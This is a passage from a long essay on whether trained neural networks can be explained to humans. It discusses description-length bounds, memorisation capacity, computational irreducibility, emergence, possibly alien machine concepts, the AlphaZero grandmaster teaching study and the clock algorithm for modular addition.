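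For a single question, this restriction is mild. A program can produce any reply by containing it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of the reply, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the reply. The bound becomes large for an explanation of everything the chatbot does. If we treat a million questions as one long question, the explanation has to contain most of the information in a million right replies.

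Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate how complex the right replies are. They suppose that no short program can write good text because nobody managed to write one before large language models. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on past failure, which Dennett warned is poor evidence of a permanent limit. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

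### How much a trillion weights can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured how much arbitrary information a network can store. The researchers trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits to record, so each sequence contained 704 bits. Since the tokens followed no rule, a model could get better at predicting them only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits it took to record the data with the model's help, and counted that saving as what the model had stored.

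As a model trained on more data, the amount it stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits. Across all the models, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits in each weight stored no data.

At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. If a long book takes up a megabyte, that is 450,000 books, and someone who read one a day would need more than 1,200 years to read them all. If the contents were random, the counting argument would rule out any much shorter text that reproduced them, and the chance of shortening the text by even three letters would be less than one in a million.

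The 450-gigabyte figure is extrapolated a long way, since the largest model measured had 20 million parameters, 50,000 times fewer than a trillion. The number of bits per parameter also varies with design and training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another family of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion parameters would hold about 100 gigabytes, still far too much for anyone to read.

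Real text isn't random. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that many passages share. The 450 gigabytes is therefore an estimate of how much a network could store, and a network trained on text will use some of that space for skills that have much shorter descriptions.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, separates facts from skills. Nobody can work out from general principles what year an obscure museum opened, so a model has to store it. If there are 500 possible years, that takes about nine bits, however the model is designed. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity and used them to test open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but newer models did no better than older ones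 of the same size. For skills, however, Li reports that a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with 70 billion on standard reasoning tests.

If Li is right, much of the information that can't be compressed is also the least mysterious. It is like the contents of a telephone directory. No short text can reproduce all the numbers, but one sentence can explain that the directory lists people alphabetically with their numbers. People mostly want explanations of a network's skills, which can be compressed. But a tenfold reduction still leaves 7 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the same skills would fit on a page.

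### A short recipe for a long network

A large network can also have a very short description that explains almost nothing about how it works. Suppose a network with a billion weights learns to play Go entirely from games against itself. At 16 bits each, the weights take up two gigabytes. The rules of Go, the design of the network and the training procedure might fit into ten kilobytes of code. The starting weights and the random choices during training can come from one short number, called a seed. Anyone who runs the code with the same seed will get the same weights, so the code and seed are a description of the network about 200,000 times shorter than the weights themselves.

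In practice, the description would also have to specify exactly how the hardware rounds numbers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the result as much as choosing all the starting weights again. But rounding rules are short too, so the Go network is still extremely simple by the standard of Kolmogorov complexity.

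An opponent who read the ten kilobytes of code would learn the rules of Go and a method for training networks, but not whether this network defends its corners well or how to make it blunder. She could spend weeks running the code to see how the network plays a given position, but that would only reproduce the network she was trying to understand. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, not its running time.

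A similar gap appears in a larger example from Dennett. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. People have shown how to build a computer out of patterns in this grid. Such a computer could play chess but would need around 10¹³ cells. A screen that showed each cell as a square millimetre would be about three kilometres across.

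The rule of the game accounts for everything on that screen, but someone who knew only the rule would have to update trillions of cells through many thousands of ticks to find the next chess move. Someone who realised that the pattern was playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or a stray pattern might damage it, but she would know something useful about the pattern that is very hard to get from the rule.

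In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They suggested that brains may be similar, so neuroscientists would do better to study how brains develop and learn than to describe the result. This is good advice for someone who wants to know where a network's abilities come from, but it doesn't help an opponent who wants to know how a game-playing network plays.

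The recipe for a language model isn't short, because it has to include the training text. Morris and colleagues estimate that the small Llama 3 model mentioned earlier was trained on about seven terabytes of text and has about 32 gigabytes of weights, so the weights are the shorter description.

### A terabyte into a paragraph

Some researchers think that networks are irreducibly complex, and that looking for simple accounts of them is a mistake. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton described how researchers tried to build human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision, and how general methods with more computing power repeatedly overtook them. He concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. But his evidence is about how to build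 systems that work. It shows that people were bad at writing down what such a system needs to know, but they may still be able to study that knowledge once a system has learned it.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply the argument to AI interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If such a reduction were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

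This argument applies only to explanations that could do the model's job, and many good explanations can't. The sentence about the telephone directory, for example, explains the directory but can't replace it. A network might similarly apply a few general procedures to a huge number of stored facts, and people could then understand the procedures without learning the facts. If a network instead consists mostly of special cases with little in common, as Hinton's remark suggests for recognizing pedestrians, a short explanation would miss most of what it does. The size of the file doesn't show which of these is true.

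A paragraph is also a very strict limit. Nobody can explain cell division in less than a kilobyte to a reader who knows no biology, yet biologists understand a good deal about it. Dennett argued against McGinn that what people can understand depends on their tools and on one another. The relevant limit is therefore the longest explanation that a group can use over years, with software to search it.

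Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists start with fronts and pressure systems rather than molecules. They argue against the hope of explaining a large model by building up from its smallest parts, but they don't conclude that people should give up on understanding AI.

### When nothing is quicker than running it

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many simple systems are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no quicker way to find out exactly what they will do than to run them step by step. Most of his examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that turn on or off according to a fixed rule. In rule 110, a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The cell will be off if all three are on, all three are off, or only the left neighbour is on. Otherwise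 it will be on. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so no general shortcut can predict everything it will do.

In a 2024 essay on machine learning, Wolfram reported training very simple systems, some of them similar to cellular automata. He found that they solved their tasks without following any plan that he could recognise. He compared training to building a wall out of odd-shaped stones that happen to fit. On this view, nobody should expect a general account of how a trained network works, because the network uses whatever bits of irreducible computation were found during training.

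Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, accepted that some systems are irreducible but questioned whether this makes them unpredictable. People usually want to know only roughly what a system will do. The physicists therefore grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks, replaced each block with a single larger cell, and looked for a new rule for the larger cells. Running the original automaton and then replacing the blocks had to give exactly the same result as replacing the blocks in the starting row and then running the new rule.

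A much easier automaton shows how details can become irrelevant. In it, a cell turns on exactly when one, but not both, of its neighbours was on at the previous step. After two steps, a cell's own starting state has come back to it through both neighbours, and the two copies cancel out. The cell is therefore on exactly when one, but not both, of the cells two places to its left and right was on at the start. Someone who looks at every second cell at every second step will see the same rule and can ignore the cells in between.

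Israeli and Goldenfeld found blurred versions of automata of every type in Wolfram's classification, including irreducible ones. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that even rule 110 became a much simpler, predictable system. An irreducible system can therefore still have a useful explanation. Nobody can predict every cell of rule 110 without running it, but a simpler rule can still hold for the blurred picture.

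The result is weaker than it may sound, because some blurred descriptions are worthless. If we call every block "grey" regardless of its contents, the rule "grey stays grey" passes the test perfectly. A blurred description is useful only if it keeps what people wanted to know. Gases happen to have such a description. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office with about 10²⁵ air molecules, each of which becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The people in the office care about the temperature and pressure, which are averages and behave very regularly.

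*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) points out that gases consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts that follow simple rules, whereas in a system that learns, such as a brain or a language model, the environment has shaped each part separately. There is therefore less reason to expect the details of a learning system to average out. The paper quotes researchers at Anthropic, who wrote that a model's mechanisms can apparently be described faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". But learning doesn't rule out simple descriptions. Evolution shaped birds individually, yet three rules about keeping apart, lining up and staying together describe how a flock avoids obstacles.

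### Weak and strong emergence

The word "emergent" has several senses, but in research on language models it usually refers to an ability that large models have and smaller ones lack. Krakauer and colleagues describe a test of three-digit addition on which accuracy rose from 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters to 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Researchers later found that some jumps like this become gradual when partly correct answers receive credit. Either way, how suddenly an ability appears as models get larger is little evidence of whether anyone can explain it once a model has it.

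Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. A property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and how they interact, but people can't easily deduce it and may have to simulate the system to find it. The moving patterns in the Game of Life are weakly emergent. A property is strongly emergent if it doesn't follow from the parts and their interactions at all, so even someone who knew everything about them and could calculate without limit couldn't deduce it. Consciousness is the usual candidate, but many philosophers doubt that strong emergence ever happens.

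Havlík writes that emergent phenomena have the status of "brute empirical facts", and argues that the abilities of language models are emergent in this way. He holds that nobody can derive what a network does as a whole from the activity of its neurons. Taken literally, this would be strong emergence, which would put a limit in principle on what can be explained. But Havlík also accepts that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding effects and randomness that its users add on purpose. Anyone with the weights can calculate that output neuron by neuron, so the network's behaviour follows from its parts and is at most weakly emergent.

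Some of Havlík's evidence concerns training. The effect of changing one starting weight by 10⁻¹⁰ shows how hard it is to predict which network training will produce. It doesn't show that the finished network is hard to explain, because researchers can study that network directly without having predicted it.

Krakauer and colleagues say a system has emergent properties only if it has reorganised itself so that a new, usually shorter description can predict its behaviour without the small details. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics because solid objects are emergent in this sense. If a network's abilities were emergent in the same way, people would have good reason to hope for a short explanation, even though emergence is usually associated with mystery. They think language models have at best shown emergent abilities, and ask researchers who claim more to find the simpler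 internal description.

A large model's ability to add may have a short explanation, even though it might look like a brute fact to someone who saw only the test scores. Gyges describes the model as turning numbers into positions on a circle or helix and rotating them. If this account is correct, it is the sort of shorter description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

### What an explanation may leave out

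In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett argued that leaving something out is a feature of successful explanations. In *Real Patterns*, he notes that engineers use Newton's physics although Einstein's is more accurate. He also notes that anyone can predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at her, but nobody could predict it by tracing light from the brick to her eye and signals through her nerves. Hardly any explanations are perfect, so a theorem about how long a perfect explanation must be does not undermine most explanations.

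It is harder to say how much an explanation can safely leave out. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a long series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found a complicated pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works much harder on each prediction. Both can get rich, and Jones may even do better because he has time to place more bets. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which pattern is right, and that the choice between them depends partly on how dangerous mistakes are.

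Jones can afford his mistakes because each one costs him a single bet and his winnings make up for it. People who want to know whether an AI system is safe may have no such way to make up for mistakes. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that these are often the cases in which something goes wrong. If a short explanation is right about 99.9% of requests and a chatbot receives a billion requests a day, the explanation will be wrong about a million a day. This is the best version of the argument from complexity. It shows that a short explanation may be least reliable where people most need it, though it doesn't show that networks lack short explanations.

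The harm from an incomplete explanation depends on what it leaves out. An explanation of a chatbot could omit every date and place name the chatbot has stored without missing anything dangerous. It could also omit the exact wording of replies and still describe what makes the chatbot refuse a request. But it must include any rare condition under which the chatbot stops refusing, which might take only a sentence to describe. Finding such a condition requires a way to search for exceptions that matter, which is a different task from making the whole explanation longer.

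A network might also have a short, accurate explanation that people cannot recognise as one. The bars in Dennett's pictures are obvious because human eyes are good at finding edges. If someone breaks the same 900 dots into groups of four and writes each group as a digit or letter, the result looks random to nearly everyone, although the pattern is as real as before and its shortest description hardly changes. Dennett adds that creatures with other senses or interests might easily notice patterns that people miss.

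## Could a network rely on concepts that no human can grasp?

Networks may have learned many patterns that people miss. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses, C_M, with the concepts its human interpreter already has, C_H. People could learn some of the machine concepts they lack, given effort and a good explanation. Any that remain are alien concepts, which matter to the network's computation but can't be translated into terms humans can grasp.

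A concept is alien only if no human could learn it, even from the best teacher, so an unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien. Someone who has never played chess lacks the concept of a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, but she can learn it in a minute.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strong principle of explanatory optimism is that "everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence" is "human-understandable". Their weak principle limits this to "most important behaviour". Both principles apply only to an intelligence "with implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". A network has implicit explanatory knowledge if its internal steps amount to an explanation of its answers, so a network that has only memorised its training data does not have it.

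They offer no arguments for either principle, although they think interpretability research needs at least the weak one. They also leave "explanatory complexity class" undefined. The strong principle is true by definition if the class contains only intelligences that humans can understand, but extremely bold if it contains every network that anyone could ever train. Nobody can test the strong principle until someone defines the class without mentioning human understanding.

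They are a little more definite about length, expecting an explanation to be in a form people can read and to grow more slowly than the number of parameters. This limit on growth is a weak requirement. If the length grew with the square root of the number of parameters, a network with a trillion parameters would need about a million characters, or one long book. Growth with the 0.9th power would also meet the requirement, but the same network would then need about 63 billion characters, or 63,000 long books.

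### Universal computers and universal explainers

The best argument for optimism comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning they can understand anything any other being can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say their principle is closely analogous to his view.

Deutsch relies on the universality of computation. Any ordinary computer can run any program that another can, given enough memory and time. A laptop from the 1990s could run a modern chess program, very slowly, with enough added storage. If some being understood things that humans could not because it thought faster or remembered more, humans could catch up by using paper and computers. Deutsch thinks no other kind of advantage is possible, because brains are physical and a universal computer can simulate any physical process. He regards believing that something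 is permanently beyond human explanation as close to believing in the supernatural.

The step from computing to understanding is the weak point. The universality of computation guarantees only that a person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a network by hand. The scientists in Dennett's story could do the same for box B, and they still had no idea why one button turned on the red light. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Some of Searle's critics reply that the man and the book together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself does not, and explanatory optimism is a claim about what a person can understand.

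Deutsch therefore needs a further claim, that a person's own thinking can take whatever form an explanation requires. People can't load a new program into their brains as they can into a laptop, and nobody has shown that learning can change a mind in every possible way. Deutsch can point out that people have understood a great deal that was no use to their ancestors, such as how stars shine. But this record would look much the same if there were also things people could never understand, because nobody can list those.

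His better argument is that people can often learn slowly and deliberately what they cannot pick up naturally, so the brain's built-in habits don't settle which concepts humans can grasp. Even if Chomsky is right that children could not pick up certain possible languages, a linguist could still write down the grammar of one and work through a sentence on paper.

Limits of time and memory are more serious in practice. A typical network with a trillion weights needs about two trillion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A person doing one per second without stopping would take more than 63,000 years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strong principle allows her to use a computer, since it concerns people who have plenty of time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools, whereas McGinn's cognitive closure concerns which concepts a mind can form at all.

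A person who uses software to apply a concept may not understand the concept herself. A hiker with a birdsong app can name every bird in a wood without being able to tell a wren from a robin on her own. If the app also shows her that one song ends in a long trill, she may soon recognise that song without it. Notes and diagrams store what a person has worked out, so it seems fair to count them as part of her, but software that makes the judgement for her gives her only the answer.

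Some concepts may always be too long for people to use in their own thinking. Suppose a network responds to a particular combination of a thousand measurements, and the combination doesn't break down into smaller patterns. Software could determine whether any new case fits, and a patient person could check the sum, but she still couldn't think with the concept. Whether to call it alien is partly a matter of definition, since only its length makes it hard to grasp. Deutsch gives a fairly good reason to doubt that any concept is out of reach for reasons unrelated to length or speed, but no reason to expect that people could learn every concept in a lifetime.

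The 2019 Conscious Entities blog post *Explaining to humans* suggests instead that networks probably use sound methods that are "in principle incomprehensible to human beings". It also describes a dilemma in building a machine to explain them. If the machine is itself a trained network, nobody will understand it either, but to write it by hand, people must already understand the network they want to explain.

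This dilemma is less serious than it looks, because people can check an explanation without knowing how anyone found it. A student can follow a proof with no idea how the mathematician thought of it. If a machine's explanation is that some part of a network detects quotation marks, a researcher can test it by switching that part off. The post also accepts that machines that explain networks could help people spot faulty ones, which requires people to understand only what has gone wrong.

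### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks and people share some concepts. For example, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports finding human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a general reason to expect this, arguing that a network's success on new cases would be a miracle if its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. Philosophers have long used the same argument to defend belief in electrons. The argument suggests that networks represent real features of the world, but people may not notice those same features.

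The best-known evidence that networks don't use the same concepts as people comes from image recognition. Someone can change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that no person notices, and a network that had correctly labelled the picture a dog will label it a cat. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and many used to assume the network was simply making a mistake.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered the photographs in a training set, in ways invisible to humans, so that a network misclassified them. They then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer, so that a picture a human would recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The invisible changes must therefore have contained information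 that is also associated with cats in ordinary photographs.

Later work has made this result look less general. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that some adversarial examples can be constructed so that a new network learns nothing useful from them, which suggests that some are just mistakes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that the invisible features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. The features may therefore depend more on one style of training than on what the images show. Neither finding overturns the original experiment, in which a network learned from patterns that people could not see.

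Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect adversarial examples to persist. They add that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a language model's reply, and that nobody yet knows how to reason about this. They therefore reject the idea that machine and human concepts will converge as networks grow, and think the gap will probably widen once machines do things that people cannot.

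People may be able to understand a pattern even if they can't see it. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that guide bees and are invisible to humans, but botanists can photograph them with special cameras and explain them. The features in the altered photographs may be similar, perhaps some regularity in fine texture that would be easy to describe once someone measured it. They are good evidence that networks use concepts people don't already have, but not that any of those concepts is impossible for humans to grasp.

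### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess allows a more direct test, because AlphaZero plays far better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract new concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead along many possible lines. The researchers took a position and compared the line AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had examined. At each step they recorded part of the network's activity as a long list of numbers, z. They then looked for another list, v, such that

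v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every step. The product v · z multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, so v acts as a scoring rule that favours the better line. If a plan worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They kept v as sparse as possible to exclude irrelevant information, and treated each v as a candidate concept.

Most candidates were of no use, so the researchers filtered them. They used only positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. They then looked for concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn. To count as not knowing a concept, the earlier version had to agree with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated it. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and checked whether it improved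 on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because activity from human games could account for them too well, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

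In the first round, three grandmasters solved 0, 4 and 3 puzzles out of 12, and the fourth solved 6 out of 16. In the last round, the first three solved 5, 7 and 5 out of 12, and the fourth solved 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

These numbers are encouraging but small. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would show a gain about 5% of the time. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Some of the student networks did train on such positions, and they learned less. The grandmasters may only have learned to look for the sort of odd move that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, although they think grandmasters already search for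 moves that aren't obvious. One of the four, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, co-wrote the 2022 study of AlphaZero's concepts, so he already knew how it played.

One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero put it on a different square first, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and only then moved it to the natural one. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn has not moved. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever, and went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to two of four new ones.

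Chess players already know how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen. AlphaZero seems novel in how it combines and weighs such ideas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, observe that it gives less weight than people do to the number of pieces it has, and more to space and active pieces. It also doesn't try to finish winning games quickly, because its training never rewarded quick wins. These priorities are unusual, but a club player could understand them all.

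The exact concepts are harder to put into words. The researchers describe one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. The grandmasters may have learned to recognise the right positions without knowing what those positions had in common, as people learn to recognise a composer's style. What they learned would fit the study's definition of a concept, which is a unit of knowledge that one can pass on to help someone with a new task, but it would not give an engineer an explanation of AlphaZero.

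The study supports the modest claim that people can learn at least some concepts that human games seem to lack. It can't support even the weak principle of optimism, which is about most of what matters in a network, because the researchers discarded more than 98% of their candidate concepts before any human saw them. Many of the discarded concepts were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but the study wasn't designed to test whether any were alien. The researchers also chose participants from the top 0.004% of ranked players, because a learner must already be close to understanding a concept, so only a few hundred people alive may be able to understand some of these concepts.

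The failures also don't show that any concept was beyond human understanding. One concept involved playing for space despite having fewer pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the teaching, but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards. The researchers suspect that human habits, such as making the king safe as early as possible, got in the way. They could describe the concept in ordinary chess language, so humans can probably grasp it.

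### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the AlphaZero study, think a lack of words is a large part of the problem. Discussing a chess game would be tiresome, for example, if players had to describe every fork from scratch. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that people want machines to follow.

The researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and adjust only the list of numbers that represents it, until prompts containing the word have the intended effect. One of their words controls the length of replies, another makes replies more varied, and a third stands for whatever the model rates as a good reply. People can use the third word in prompts and read the replies to learn what the model rates highly.

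Using a new word also helps researchers avoid assuming too much. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, because "sentiment" suggests that the unit tracks exactly what people mean by the word, when it probably differs in ways nobody has checked.

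The title of their paper is stronger than its argument. They accept that a long description in ordinary language may be possible for any concept. If so, people could understand AI with their existing vocabulary, though it would be as awkward as having to describe a house every time because they lacked the word "house". They also accept that people can name a concept without understanding it. A child can ask someone to turn on the electricity without knowing what electricity is. People might likewise use a new word to control a network without knowing what it stands for in the network.

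*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes an attempt to find out by asking the model. The researchers trained a new word to make a model give incorrect answers, starting from the list of numbers that represents the word "single". When given a questionnaire about the new word, the model replied that it called for incorrect answers, even though "single" gives no clue to that meaning. But the researchers had chosen a concept that anyone can understand. A model might describe an alien concept just as fluently and get it wrong, as language models do when they say they added two numbers by carrying the one. Researchers would have to test the model's description against its behaviour.

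### How would anyone recognise an alien concept?

One way to test whether people grasp a network's concept is to see if they can predict when it applies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a person could discuss a concept with the model, take quizzes from it, and then classify new examples. Researchers would compare the person's classifications with the model's. This works even if neither the person nor the model can define the concept.

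*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends a more demanding test, based on the work of the computer scientist Donald Michie. In 1988 Michie called machine learning "ultra-strong" if the machine could teach people what it had learned. The strongest evidence of this would be that people could then solve problems they could not solve before.

Go players may already have passed a version of this test. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human play improved after AlphaGo, an earlier relative of AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yet according to Hewitt and colleagues, nobody has worked out the general concept behind AlphaGo's most famous move in that match, the 37th of the second game. Evidently, people can learn to play better Go from a machine without being able to explain all of its moves.

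Failures to learn are harder to interpret. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), researchers tried to teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. Participants practised on electrical circuits, then faced two other kinds of problem with a similar structure. Some taught themselves, some read explanations generated with the help of a language model, and some read short explanations by human experts. The machine-generated explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy. But the strategy can't have been beyond human understanding, because human experts had explained it in writing.

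*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) calls the discoveries of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, "unlearnable". So far, AlphaFold has not given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. The paper qualifies its claim with "yet", which seems wise, because AlphaFold's designers built it to predict shapes, not to teach, and people have had only a few years to learn from it.

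To establish that a concept is alien, researchers would first have to show that the network uses it, for example by overwriting the relevant activity and watching the behaviour change. They would also need evidence that it was one concept rather than a collection of special cases. Teaching it to a second network, as Schut and colleagues did, could provide some if that network learned from a few examples and did well on new ones. People would then have to keep failing to predict the concept despite good teachers, plenty of time and any notes they liked. Finally, researchers would have to rule out that the concept was merely too long. If a very small network learned it easily, that would be good evidence that length was not the problem.

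The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could find concepts that no human can grasp. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that if people could not translate any of a creature's supposed language, they would have no good reason to think it was a language. This objection applies only partly to networks, because researchers can show that a pattern of activity affects a network's behaviour, and that another network can learn it, before they have any idea what it means.

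A failure to teach or translate one concept is weak evidence that no human can grasp it. Suppose that one candidate concept in a hundred is beyond human grasp, and that people also fail to learn 40% of the others in a short experiment. If people then fail to learn a particular concept, the probability that it is beyond human grasp rises from 1% to only about 2.5%. After five independent failures, it would be about 50%. But five experiments that use the same kind of puzzle, or the same model as a teacher, may all fail for the same reason, so they would count for much less than five attempts by people who had each found a different way to teach the concept.

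## What do the successes and failures of interpretability so far show about limits?

Most interpretability researchers try to work out how a single network works, or how it does one particular thing. Few try to teach people a network's concepts. The most complete explanation so far is of a small network that adds numbers.

### Adding on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112. The count starts again at 0 after 112, much as hours start again after twelve on a clock, so 100 + 50 makes 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

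The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It starts by turning each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, so that counting through all 113 positions goes round the circle k times. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. Its attention heads and neurons then combine the two angles, using identities that many people learn at school:

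cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These give the angle of the sum. The last step scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. The sum wraps around at 113 without an extra step, because 113 positions always make a whole number of turns.

One frequency would not be enough. If k is 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answer next to it scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer next to it scores about −2.

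The researchers checked this account in several ways. The weights that turn the neurons' activity into scores match the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their size. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the scores. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. These results suggest that the parts of the computation the explanation leaves out made the network less accurate overall.

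The account also explains why accuracy on unseen sums jumped suddenly. During training, the researchers measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. They found that the adding circuit had grown gradually over thousands of steps before the jump. The jump came when a standard part of training that shrinks the weights removed the memorised answers.

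Other networks learn the same sums differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who named this procedure the "clock" and found that some networks use another, the "pizza", or run several procedures in parallel. The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. This fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, but the network can use a second frequency for those pairs. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) reports similar variety among thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks, which performed equally well but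 could work very differently inside.

This variety means researchers can't explain one network and assume the next works the same way. It doesn't make either network unexplainable, since both procedures are short and use mathematics that people already had.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Nanda and colleagues' checks don't settle how much of a network an explanation must cover to count as complete. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures an explanation's completeness by how short a proof of the network's accuracy it makes possible.

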